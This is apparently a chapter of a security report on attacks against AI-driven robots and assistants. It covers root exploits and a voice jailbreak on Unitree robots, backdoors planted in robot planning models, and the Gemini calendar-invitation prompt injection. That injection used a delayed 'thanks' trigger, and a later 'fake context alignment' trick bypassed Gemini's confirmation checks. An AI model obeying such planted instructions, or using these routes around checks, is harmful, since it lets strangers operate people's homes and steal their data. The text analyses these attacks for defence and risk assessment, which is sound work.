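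## Robots attacked by radio, by speech and through a tampered model

An attacker with root access to a robot might be able to switch off an emergency brake that runs as software. Researchers have repeatedly gained root access to robots from Unitree, a Chinese company and one of the largest makers of robot dogs and humanoids. They got in over Bluetooth, through a local network and by talking to the robot.

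Unitree attracts more scrutiny than most makers. Researchers choose its robots mainly because they are available and affordable, according to Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Other makers' robots may be no safer. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that a team at Darknavy, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, gained control of a Deep Robotics robot dog in an hour.

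### A Wi-Fi password that the robot runs as a command

The owner of a Unitree robot connects it to Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on this feature that gives an attacker root access to the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

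The robot accepts only encrypted set-up messages, but Unitree had built fixed encryption keys into the firmware, and Makris had published them in July. A sender who has the keys can easily pass the robot's authentication check. The robot then hands the network name and password to a script that runs with root privileges, without checking whether they contain commands. If the attacker puts a command in either field, the robot runs it when it tries to connect to the network.

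As with SQL injection, the standard remedy is to pass the text in a form that the script can't interpret as a command.

The attacker has to come within Bluetooth range, usually tens of metres, but doesn't have to touch the robot, know who owns it or get the victim to do anything. The keys were probably the hardest part to obtain, but after July anyone could copy them.

*CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the disclosure notice from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), gives the flaw an estimated CVSS score of 7.3 out of 10, with an attack vector of "adjacent". This score looks too low. It assumes that the attacker already has some privileges on the robot, which AHA! calls somewhat misleading because the authentication is so easy to bypass. It also assumes that the attack has no effect on availability, although Makris's published demonstration reboots the robot. With no privileges required and a high impact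 on availability, the same formula gives 8.8.

### How one robot could infect the next

A compromised robot can use its own Bluetooth radio to attack other robots. Makris and Finisterre called the flaw "wormable" because malware on one robot could find and take over others within range without human help. An attacker doesn't need a separate version of the attack for each of the four models, since NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists them as sharing firmware.

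Robots can also walk, so the attacker doesn't have to stay near the later victims. AHA! describes a scenario in which police send a robot into a hostage situation or to defuse a bomb. Someone inside takes control of it and walks it back towards other robots, which it infects as soon as they are in range. Makris told IEEE Spectrum he was worried about police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2 and had not responded when he tried to warn them.

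It's less clear how far such an infection would spread. The vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) marks the flaw as not automatable, which seems to conflict with calling it "wormable", and lists only a proof of concept as evidence of exploitation. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that this would depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots. An infection could spread through a warehouse full of Unitree robots, but a single robot in a private house may never come within Bluetooth range of another.

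### Unitree's response, and two more flaws

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to AHA!, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. It stopped replying to the researchers that month. On 29 September, nine days after the public disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed the Bluetooth flaw.

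In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks, but he told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

In August 2026, two more routes to root access became public, both on the G1 EDU, a version of the smaller humanoid. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reported that one researcher found both in about three months. In one, an attacker who can reach the robot's internal messaging system needs only five messages and no password to plant a file on the robot and make it run the file as root.

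The other route starts over Bluetooth. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its secret key, and Unitree's cloud service decrypted it for anyone with a free account, without checking that they owned the robot. Unitree added that check in July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, so only a robot's owner could still use the service to get its key.

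The ownership check may not have fully closed the Bluetooth route. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), published a month later, still describes an attack that requires neither pairing nor credentials. It covers firmware up to version 1.5.2, and The Hacker News could not confirm that any later version fixes either flaw.

### A remote control without encryption

How quickly a maker can fix a flaw depends partly on where it is. Unitree could add the ownership check to its own server, so every robot benefited at once, but a flaw in the G1's remote control may remain for the robots' whole working life.

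Three Darknavy researchers, Qu Shipei, Xu Zikai and Xiao Xuangan, described the remote-control flaw in December 2025 at 39C3, the yearly congress that also hosted the talk on Tesla's Autopilot. According to heise's *39C3*, Unitree had removed the markings from the radio chip, so the team used a software-defined radio and educated guesswork to find out how it communicated. The link was unencrypted. A receiver recognizes its controller mainly by a two-byte value, which has only 65,536 possibilities, so the researchers tried them until one worked.

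In a recorded demonstration, the attackers steered a Unitree G1 robot that they had never touched and whose pairing password they didn't know. Unitree replied that it could fix this vulnerability only in its next generation of hardware.

The attack requires more equipment than UniPwn, because most people don't own a software-defined radio. The radio would count as one specialised item on the six-factor scale of Nassi and colleagues, and score 2 out of 3. The attacker also gains less at first, because the owner's controller allows less than root access does.

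### One sentence to the voice agent

Some robots use a language model to translate spoken requests into code they can run. Unitree's Go2 comes with a version of ChatGPT for this purpose, according to *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, from Penn's ASSET Center. In 2024 the RoboPAIR researchers tested jailbreaks on robots using white-box, grey-box and black-box access to the models. Liu and colleagues report that the researchers made both simulated and real robots carry out unsafe actions.

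At GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, Qu and Xu of the Darknavy team took over a Unitree humanoid with a spoken command and used it to infect others. The robot cost about 100,000 yuan (14,200 dollars), and the flaw was in its built-in AI agent, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). Creative Collaboration's *Some humanoid robots can be hacked through voice commands, demonstration shows* (2025) reports that the first robot was online and the second offline, and that a robot struck a mannequin during the demonstration. Disconnecting a robot from the internet therefore doesn't protect it from an infected robot nearby.

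These reports are second-hand and leave the competition's date uncertain. Much of the coverage appeared in December 2025, but in November Fanatical Futurist had already described the competition as a few weeks old.

The researchers' own summary of their congress talk is better evidence. *Skynet Starter Kit* (Qu) describes using a single spoken or typed sentence to jailbreak the agent and then run the team's own code on the robot with root privileges. heise calls the same attack a prompt injection. Both terms fit, because the attacker addressed the robot directly and got its model to do something it should have refused.

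The sentence gave the attacker so much control because the G1's agent could run system commands as root. If Unitree had limited the agent to a fixed list of movements, an attacker could still have used a persuasive sentence to make the robot walk into something, but wouldn't have gained access to the operating system.

The attacker needs to be within earshot or have some way to send the agent text. They might even deliver the sentence inaudibly, as other researchers did with smart speakers. The attacker's location hardly mattered once Qu and his colleagues combined the jailbreak with a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service, which they say let them take complete control of any internet-connected Unitree robot.

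Finding the sentence took considerable skill. The team inspected the hardware, extracted the firmware, analysed the radio signals and reverse-engineered programs that Unitree had deliberately scrambled. Not all of that work was for the voice attack, but a passer-by talking to a G1 would be unlikely to stumble on a sentence that gives root access. Someone who got a working sentence from another person would only need to repeat it, at least until Unitree changed the agent.

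### Tampering with the model before installation

All of these attacks target a robot already in use. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the model before the manufacturer or owner installs it, for instance through its training examples, a downloaded model file or an *adapter* (a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model to a new task). The attacker needs no access to any particular robot at this stage.

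For an ordinary instruction $x$, the attacker wants the robot to produce the correct plan $y$. When the instruction also contains the trigger $\tau$, the robot should produce the attacker's plan $y^*$. In a simple version, the attacker chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\ell\big(F_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{x}\ell\big(F_\theta(x\oplus\tau),\,y^*\big).$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from the desired plan, $x\oplus\tau$ is the instruction with the trigger added, and $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker gives to the backdoor. An attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's training data aims for the same result less directly.

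In BALD, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues describe, the trigger can be a chosen word, a particular situation around the robot, or text that the robot looks up. Other researchers have used physical objects as triggers. A common word would set off the backdoor by accident and might expose it, while a rare one probably requires the attacker or an accomplice to be there to say it.

The backdoor may remain even after the manufacturer trains the model further for its own robot. INFUSE, another method in the survey, is designed to create backdoors that survive such training. TrojanRobot, which puts the backdoor in the model that interprets the camera's images, was tested on a real robot.

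Some attackers can subvert a model without changing it. Developers often include a few worked examples in a model's instructions to show how it should plan a task. Liu and colleagues cite an attack in which poisoning a small number of these examples produced faulty plans or programs under conditions the attacker chose. The attacker needs access to the examples, which may be easier to get than access to the training data.

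A visitor can activate the backdoor by saying the trigger word near the robot, without understanding AI or even knowing that the backdoor exists. An attacker who gets into the supply chain once could affect every robot that uses the tampered model.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

To catch backdoors that ordinary tests miss, Liu and colleagues recommend recording where the data and model files came from, checking that nobody has altered them, and searching for triggers. The owner of a finished robot can rarely do any of this.

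PROTEA, a defence from the same survey, is instead designed for a planning model that may produce dangerous plans. A second language model must approve each plan before the robot acts on it. If the second model comes from a different source, a word that triggers the planner's backdoor should have no special effect on it.

The protection depends on the two models being independent. If they belong to the same model family or rely on the same false information about the room, the judge may repeat the planner's mistake. A large model may also be too slow to check every movement.

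Another approach replaces the judge with formal rules. Safety Chip translates written safety requirements into temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements such as "never open the valve before the pump has stopped", and removes actions that would break them. Persuasive wording can't make the program ignore a rule, but the program enforces only the rules that people thought to specify.

Neither approach works well on models that output motor commands directly, because there is no plan to read. Researchers have built backdoors for these models too. One, SilentDrift, adds small deviations that accumulate as the robot moves, so a monitor that checks one step at a time may find nothing wrong.

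Counting only prevented attacks can also make a defence look better than it is, because a judge that rejected every plan would stop all attacks but make the robot useless. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to also report how much a defence slows the robot and how often it blocks legitimate tasks.

### From agreement to movement

Many studies of robot jailbreaks count an attack as successful if the model accepts a harmful request. This overstates the physical danger, because the model must also produce a plan that achieves the attacker's goal and the robot must be able to carry it out. For example, a robot dog without an arm can't pick up a knife, even if its language model accepts a request to do so.

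A plan can also fail because the target is out of reach, the robot lacks the necessary skill, or its collision avoidance stops it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, explain that a target can be out of date by the time the robot moves, and that an action must suit the robot's joints, grippers and points of support. The same motion may therefore be easy for one arm and impossible for another.

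Liu and colleagues propose measuring the stages separately. If the plan meets the attacker's goal in $n_p$ of $N$ tests, and the final state of the world meets it in $n_e$ of them, the success rates for planning and execution are

$$\text{P-ASR}=\frac{n_p}{N},\qquad \text{E-ASR}=\frac{n_e}{N}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees to 90 of 100 harmful requests and produces working plans for 60, and the robot carries out 15. P-ASR is 0.60 and E-ASR is 0.15, so the robot carried out a quarter of the working plans. Using the 90 per cent agreement rate as the headline figure would overstate the rate of actual harm sixfold.

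Judging an attack by whether the model agrees to it can also understate the danger, because a model may refuse in words while the robot still acts, or give a harmless explanation while sending a dangerous speed or position to the motors. BadRobot, an early study of jailbreaks on physical robots, drew attention to this mismatch. An attacker may not need to cause a harmful movement, since freezing a robot at the wrong moment can be just as serious.

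An attacker with root access no longer has to get a plan out of the model, but may still need further work to cause physical harm. The published UniPwn demonstration only rebooted the robot. Darknavy's team had to get past the limits on complex movements in the cheaper "Air" version of the G1 humanoid. Unitree had hidden the relevant code behind a custom virtual machine with about 80 instructions of its own, which took the team two weeks to decode, according to heise. They could then make the robot punch a test dummy when it received a codeword.

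In a separate demonstration for the news service Yicai, Qu took about a minute to gain control of a Unitree humanoid. According to Qiao, the light on its head turned from blue to red, and the robot stopped obeying its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Qu's team had prepared the attack beforehand, so the minute shows how long a victim would have to react but doesn't include the time spent developing the attack.

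### Which entry points researchers have studied

The attacks on Unitree's robots mostly entered through radios and networks, but academic researchers have mostly studied other entry points. Liu and colleagues found 58 studies of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026. The table shows how many of each covered each of their twelve entry points.

| Entry point | Attack studies | Defence studies |
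|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action and tool interface | 29 | 46 |
| Task plan | 17 | 22 |
| Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User instruction | 15 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Physical scene | 10 | 5 |
| Internal network and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Execution control | 5 | 18 |
| World state | 4 | 8 |
| Other robots | 4 | 4 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 |

The attack column adds up to 149 because most studies appear in several rows. A study gets a label for the place where the attack enters and often for the places it later affects. RoboPAIR, for example, enters through the user's instruction but also counts under the task plan and the action interface. So not all of the 29 studies in the action row describe attacks that started there.

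The counts measure research attention, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to how easy a topic is to test. Altering an image and recording a model's output is much easier than running a fleet of robots, and much of the research still relies mainly on simulation.

The low count for networks also reflects the survey's selection of studies, which left out most conventional robot security research and kept only work that bears on AI-controlled systems. A Bluetooth flaw like UniPwn could easily fall outside the survey even though it gives an attacker full control of the robot. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that jailbreaks have attracted most of the attention while the rest of the robot remains largely unexplored. They found ten vulnerabilities when they examined the complete system of one robot, Unitree's Go2.

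## A calendar invitation that operates a home

Few researchers have studied attacks through the text that a device's model fetches for its owner. These attacks don't require a radio, a laser or a place to hang a sign. In 2025 Nassi and colleagues turned on a boiler, switched on lights and opened windows in a flat by sending invitations to a Google Calendar account.

The attack targeted Gemini, which can read a user's emails and calendar and operate appliances connected to Google Home. The boiler and the windows received a command from the account that normally controls them, so the attack didn't rely on any flaw in those devices.

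### From an event title to the windows

At the time, Gemini divided its work among several *agents*, components built on a language model, each with its own tools. A model called the *orchestrator* handled the conversation with the user, planned the steps and called the agents. The Calendar agent could list, add and delete meetings, the Google Home agent could operate appliances, and the Utilities agent could open apps and web pages on a phone.

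The attacker sends the victim an invitation with instructions in its title, and Google Calendar adds the event. Later the victim asks Gemini about the week's events. Gemini's orchestrator calls the Calendar agent, which returns a list of events, and this brings the attacker's title into the conversation. Gemini answers the question, and when the victim says "thanks", it follows the attacker's instructions and opens the windows.

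Cohen said the team wrote its instructions in plain English, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025). Most of the wording was plain, but the titles also named the tool Gemini should use and imitated the formatting around calendar data, which made the instructions seem to come from outside the event list. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a model classifies the source of text largely by its style. Writing such a title requires some knowledge of how these assistants work.

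An attacker can make the strange title harder for a victim to notice by sending six invitations. Calendar's interface shows only the five most recent events, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, so the invitation with the instructions can sit behind a "Show more" button, where Gemini still reads it.

The researchers used the same method for attacks that didn't involve appliances. They made Gemini delete a meeting, read abuse aloud, and open a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location through its internet address. They also made it join a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. To steal the titles of the user's meetings, they sent two invitations. One made Gemini write the titles into a web address, and the other made it open that address when the user said "thanks". The server at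 that address then had a record of six meetings.

### Why Gemini had to wait for "thanks"

Google had foreseen that someone might trick one agent into starting another. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent kept its working context private and passed back only its output. An instruction in an event title could mislead the Calendar agent, but that agent could not start the Google Home agent.

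This protection had a gap because the attacker's text was in the output. A list of events has to include their titles, and the orchestrator has to read the list to answer the user.

Another rule applied at that point, which PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes as a ban on using tools that can access sensitive information in the same conversation turn (one user message and the assistant's response) that untrusted data arrives. Yair later wrote in SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) that Google's protections stopped an injected instruction from immediately activating an unrelated agent. If the title had told Gemini to open the windows at once, the attack would have failed.

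So the invitation's title told Gemini to wait until the user said a word such as "thanks" or "great". That word started a new turn, in which no outside data arrived. The orchestrator, which was allowed to start agents, followed the instruction still in the conversation and called the Google Home agent. This didn't break the rule, which covered only the turn in which the calendar data arrived.

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, demonstrated this trick against Gemini in February 2024, a year before Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks to Google. In Embrace the Red's *Google Gemini*, he calls the underlying weakness a *confused deputy*, the usual name for a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Gemini had the owner's permission to open the windows, and the attacker got Gemini to use it.

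A rule that covered the whole conversation would have blocked the delayed command. Nassi and colleagues recommend that once a tool has brought in outside data, the assistant should start another agent only if the user confirms it. This would be less convenient, since someone who asked about the day's meetings and then asked the assistant to turn on the lights would have to confirm a request they had just made.

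### What the attacker needs from the victim

The attacker must know the victim's email address, but whether that's enough depends on the victim's calendar settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the invitation by email. The known-senders setting keeps a stranger's invitation off the calendar, but one from a colleague or a former partner may still be added.

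Nassi and colleagues argue that most people keep the default setting and don't know the risk. They say Google gives users a reason to avoid the stricter option by warning that senders may learn they aren't in the user's contacts. They also say many plausible attackers, such as a spouse or a boss who wants to track a target's location, already know the victim.

Andy Wen, a senior director of security for Google Workspace, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default settings on who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that they had also demonstrated some of the attacks with an email subject or a document title. That answers Wen's objection for attacks such as the Zoom call, which they started with an email, but the paper describes the appliance attacks only with calendar invitations. If Wen is right, fewer people could have opened the windows with an invitation,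 because a stranger would have needed a victim who had loosened the settings. An email would probably have worked instead, since Gemini also reads email subjects.

The victim must also have appliances connected to Google Home and use the Gemini mobile app, which gave access to those appliances. Attacks that launch other apps worked only on Android, because they rely on the permissions Android gives an assistant. Finally, the victim has to ask Gemini about the events, since reading them in the calendar doesn't trigger the attack.

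Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack. The victim has to do something, but many people do it several times a day. In CVSS, this would count as passive user interaction.

### The likelihood score, with and without defences

Most of the attacks by Nassi and colleagues get the same score on the six-factor scale. The researchers also estimated what an attacker would need against an assistant with all the main defences they recommend.

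| Factor | Original attack | With the recommended defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (doctoral-level skill in AI) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (an email address) | 0 (how the defences work internally) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
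| User interaction | 2 (a frequent action) | 2 (a frequent action) |

The averages are

$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6}=2.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6}\approx 1.17,$$

which means "very likely" without the defences and "unlikely" with them. The one exception among the original attacks is phishing, which scores 0 for user interaction because the victim has to type in personal details. Its average is 2.17, or "likely".

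The recommended defences include the rule about outside data and a limit on how many tools or agents the assistant can use for one request. A simple filter would look for signs such as the @ symbol, which the injected titles used to call an agent. Another check would process the request twice, with and without the outside data, and ask the user to confirm if the results differed. For example, if the assistant would open the windows only after reading the calendar, the command probably came from the calendar.

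All eight points the attack loses come from equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time. The defences make it much harder to write an invitation that works, so fewer people have the skill to do it. But anyone who has the address and can get past the calendar settings can still get text to Gemini.

The lower score applies to an attacker who has to find a way past the defences. The scale has no separate score for an attacker who copies an invitation title that already works.

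The defended score is also one point below the next band. At 8 out of 18, it would be "moderately likely", and the risk from opening the windows would rise from medium to high. The original score would drop a band if it lost one point, but that would make less difference. The risk from the windows would fall from critical to very high, and every threat that Nassi and colleagues rated high or worse would still be at least high.

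### Is it 73 per cent?

Nassi and colleagues state that 73 per cent of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk, a figure that news reports repeated. Their text puts the 14 threats into these groups:

| Risk | Threats | Risk with the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening the windows; streaming video of the user; stealing emails; a self-spreading worm | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing | Medium |
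| High | Turning on the boiler; switching the lights; locating the user; offensive content | Low |
| Medium | Spam; deleting events; downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

Ten of the 14 threats (71 per cent) are in the top three groups. The paper's summary table appears to count video streaming twice, once for the Gemini mobile app and once for Google Assistant, which gives 11 of 15 (73 per cent). Both percentages depend on which scenarios the researchers chose to include and how they divided them. Adding more kinds of spam, for example, would change the figure without making Gemini any safer or more dangerous.

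The researchers are similarly inconsistent about disinformation. They rate its effect on safety as minor in the text but negligible in the table. On their grid, a minor effect would make the risk medium instead of low, though it wouldn't change the headline figure.

The rating for the windows matters most for a home, and it depends on a debatable judgement. Nassi and colleagues rate the harm to safety as severe, because a burglar could climb in. The critical rating comes from privacy, because someone could photograph the occupant through the open window. According to Wired, the Tel Aviv demonstration used smart shutters, which rolled up from four windows. Raising a shutter exposes a room to view, but a burglar would still have to get past the glass.

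A burglar would also have trouble with timing. An attacker can send the invitation at any time, which earns the top score on the scale, but the windows open only when the victim next asks about meetings and says "thanks". The victim may well be at home then and close them. A change to the boiler is harder to notice. Nassi and colleagues note that someone who is away might not discover it for hours or days, and they rate the financial harm as minor (less than 100 dollars).

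### What the demonstrations leave open

For ethical reasons, the researchers attacked only their own accounts, so they knew which appliances were connected and could name them in the event titles. A stranger would have to guess, or include commands for several common appliances. The score for knowledge doesn't reflect this, because it counts only the need for an email address.

The researchers recorded videos of the attacks but didn't publish success rates. The videos are enough to establish a flaw, but they don't show whether the windows would open on nine attempts out of ten or on one. That would matter a great deal to an attacker with a single target, but less to one sending thousands of invitations, because sending each extra one takes almost no effort.

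The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and some could reasonably be different, though not by enough to make the attack look difficult. They gave expertise 2 points, the score for an attacker with a computing degree, yet told Wired that practically anyone could develop a prompt injection. Rehberger was more cautious, saying the attacks might take a hacker some effort. The 3 points for preparation fit an attacker who already has an invitation title that works. If an attacker starting from nothing needed between a week and a month, the total would fall from 15 to 13, which is rated "likely".

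### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to its request for 90 days to deal with them. That June, in Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), the company described five protections it was building into Gemini:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove them before Gemini answers.
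- Extra instructions around the outside content remind the model to stick to the user's task.
- Filters block external images and remove suspicious links.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm risky actions.
- A notice tells the user when Gemini has blocked something.

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks to make it more resistant to them. Some of the protections existed in some form before the study, but Nassi and colleagues say they were either ineffective or not yet in use during the tests.

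The confirmations matter most for appliances. In its full response to the paper, Google said it now required explicit approval for potentially risky operations, including device control. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) also reported new confirmations when Gemini controls devices or opens links. Wen told Wired that some actions should not be fully automated.

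Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, and the longer version, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair reproduce on their website, refers to "theoretical scenarios". The description suits some of the 14 threats. The researchers did not repeat the disinformation attack, which Rehberger had already demonstrated, and they describe the worm as something an attacker could build. But they operated the appliances on video using Google's live service, so those attacks were not theoretical. Google may have meant that no criminal had used the techniques, as Wen told Wired. The same response says that Google "investigated and fixed these issues", which suggests that it treated them as real flaws.

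Google tested its fixes by repeating the original attacks and many variations, and The Decoder's *Attackers can hijack Google Gemini with a simple prompt* reported that the defences were active in all Gemini apps. Such tests are useful, but attackers will look for new methods when old ones stop working. In earlier tests on Gemini 2.0 by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, attacks adapted to a particular defence succeeded more often than before in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek.

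### Regaining control through phone notifications

Yair looked for a new method himself. SafeBreach, the security company where he works, reported the result to Google on 17 August 2025, less than two weeks after the calendar attacks became public, and published it in June 2026.

Google's fix blocked the old trick. Yair planted instructions for Gemini to open the windows when the user said "yes" or "thanks", and Gemini refused every time. But it did open them if it had first asked the user whether to do so and the user had said "yes". Yair inferred that Google's check compared the user's last message with Gemini's previous one to see whether the "yes" made sense as permission.

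He therefore needed Gemini to ask for permission without the user noticing. One version put the real question in a language the user probably didn't understand, followed by a harmless question in English. Another put the real question in on-screen text that the voice assistant didn't read aloud. In each case the user answered the harmless question, and the check counted the answer as consent to open the windows. Yair called this *fake context alignment*, because the check examined a different conversation from the one the user thought they were having.

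The instructions arrived in a phone notification, which Gemini reads when a user asks about new messages. An attacker could send one through WhatsApp, SMS, Slack or any other app that shows notifications, and might need only a phone number. Calendar settings do not protect against this. Voice assistants suit the attack because people often use them without looking at the screen, such as while driving or cooking, and because Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question.

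With this method, Yair regained control of windows, a boiler and lights. He also opened a Zoom call, though for that test he set the phone to redirect a trusted web address to his own server. In the earlier study, the researchers had failed to make Gemini store false information in its long-term memory or schedule repeated actions. Yair did both, making Gemini save a false name for the user and schedule a task to read recent messages every evening at eight.

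The confirmations failed here because they took place in the conversation the attacker had corrupted. If Gemini asks for permission in its own words, an attacker who controls those words can mislead the user about what they are approving. A separate program could instead display a fixed message, such as "Open the living-room window?", with a confirmation button. The user could still press the button carelessly, but injected text couldn't change the message.

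Yair's results also cast doubt on the estimate of what it takes to get past good defences. Nassi and colleagues had expected an attacker to need a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge and several months. Yair worked mainly by trial and error and deduced from outside how the check behaved. His attack would score about 3 for equipment, 3 for window of opportunity, 2 for knowledge and 2 for user interaction. These total 10 points, or "moderately likely", even with zero for expertise and preparation time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Nassi and colleagues' low score assumed stricter defences than Google seems to have used.

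SafeBreach, which sells security testing, gave no success rates for the new attacks. On 14 November 2025, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped them. This second fix works by recognising malicious text, so its success depends on how well the classifier handles new wording. Paganini notes in *Fake Context Alignment* that similar risks can arise whenever a voice assistant handles the user's commands and untrusted content in the same system.

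### More invitations, and other companies' assistants

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed another attack that used a calendar invitation (The Hacker News, *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites*, 2026). This time the instructions were in the event's description. When the victim asked about their schedule, Gemini summarised a day's private meetings, copied the summary into a new event and gave the victim a harmless answer. With the calendar settings many companies use, the attacker could read the new event.

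Google has since fixed this flaw, which didn't involve appliances. Exploiting it did not require a "thanks" or a second service, as the attack on the windows did, because reading the meetings and creating the event are both ordinary calendar tasks. A rule against one agent starting another would therefore not have prevented the attack.

Google now presents indirect prompt injection as an ongoing problem. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on." His team collects new attacks, generates variations, and uses them to retrain the classifiers and Gemini itself. In urgent cases, the team can change fixed rules about confirmations, links and combinations of tools without waiting for retraining. Gavish says that attacks now succeed less often, but he gives no rates, so outsiders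 can't tell how much safer Gemini has become.

Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that blocking these attacks as a class requires new fundamental science. Gemini's record so far is consistent with that view. Each time Google stopped a published attack, researchers found another route or another way to phrase the instructions.

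Nassi and colleagues expect some future attacks to need even less from the attacker or the victim. Some phones already use a language model to summarise notifications as they arrive, so a malicious message could reach the model before the user asks for anything. An attacker might also hide instructions in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps and wait for anyone nearby to ask an assistant where to eat. That attacker wouldn't need the victim's address or phone number, but couldn't choose the victim. The researchers did not test either idea.

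The same weakness affects other companies' products. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity showed that instructions hidden in a web page could make the AI agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that Zenity found more than 20 security problems in AI browsers and extensions from five companies, including Google and Anthropic. An agent that can use any website its owner has logged in to could presumably use one that controls a home, although these products don't normally operate boilers.

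Amazon's Alexa is a closer rival to Gemini in the home, and its published security record looks better. BGR's *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* (2026) found no widely known, unpatched flaw that would let an attacker take over a current Alexa device remotely. Most of the attacks it describes require physical access or a victim who clicks a malicious link or uses a malicious skill. None uses text that the assistant reads on its owner's behalf, so they reveal little about how Alexa would handle an invitation like the one that opened the windows.

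## Who attacks with words: contests, incidents and practitioners

Security researchers attacked Gemini using their own accounts. They showed that a stranger could operate someone's home by sending an invitation, but their work isn't evidence that any stranger has tried. Public contests give a better idea of who can write a working injection, because hundreds of people have entered them. Scans of the web give some idea of who is already trying.

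### A contest to hijack an email assistant

In December 2024 Microsoft opened a contest to take over a simulated email assistant. Each participant wrote an email, which the organisers added to an inbox, and a simulated user then asked the assistant about the messages there. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address without the user requesting it. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMail-Inject* that 839 people made 461,640 attempts in two phases, the second ending in April 2025.

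The first phase had four tasks. In the simplest, the user asked for a summary of the two latest emails, one of which came from the attacker. In another, the user asked for a summary of ten emails. In the other two, the assistant searched the inbox by topic, so the attacker had to write an email that the search would find. One of these also required the assistant to copy a profit forecast from a different email into the message it sent.

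The assistant ran on either Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The organisers tested five defences:

- *Spotlighting* replaces the spaces in outside text with a random string and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way.
- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier, looks for injections in the wording of an email.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, to detect a change of task.
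- An *LLM judge* is a second language model that decides whether an email contains an injection.
- The last defence combined the other four.

Participants knew which defence they were facing and how it worked, and after each attempt they learned which steps had succeeded. But they couldn't see the assistant's replies and didn't know its system prompt or the exact name of the tool that sends emails.

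In the first phase, 292 teams made about 371,000 attempts. The organisers also recorded what the assistant would have done with the emails that a defence detected. The table gives rounded figures for the emails that reached the assistant.

| Result | Undetected emails | Detected emails |
|---|---|---|
| All emails | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| The assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| It also used the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
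| It also sent the right message | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Less than 1 per cent of attempts, about 3,000, succeeded completely. The detectors stopped another 21,400 that would have worked, or 88 per cent of the emails that got the assistant to send the right message. The assistant called the email tool for 19 per cent of the detected emails but only 4 per cent of the undetected ones, so disguising an attack seems to have weakened it. Part of this gap may come from harmless emails that participants sent to test the defences.

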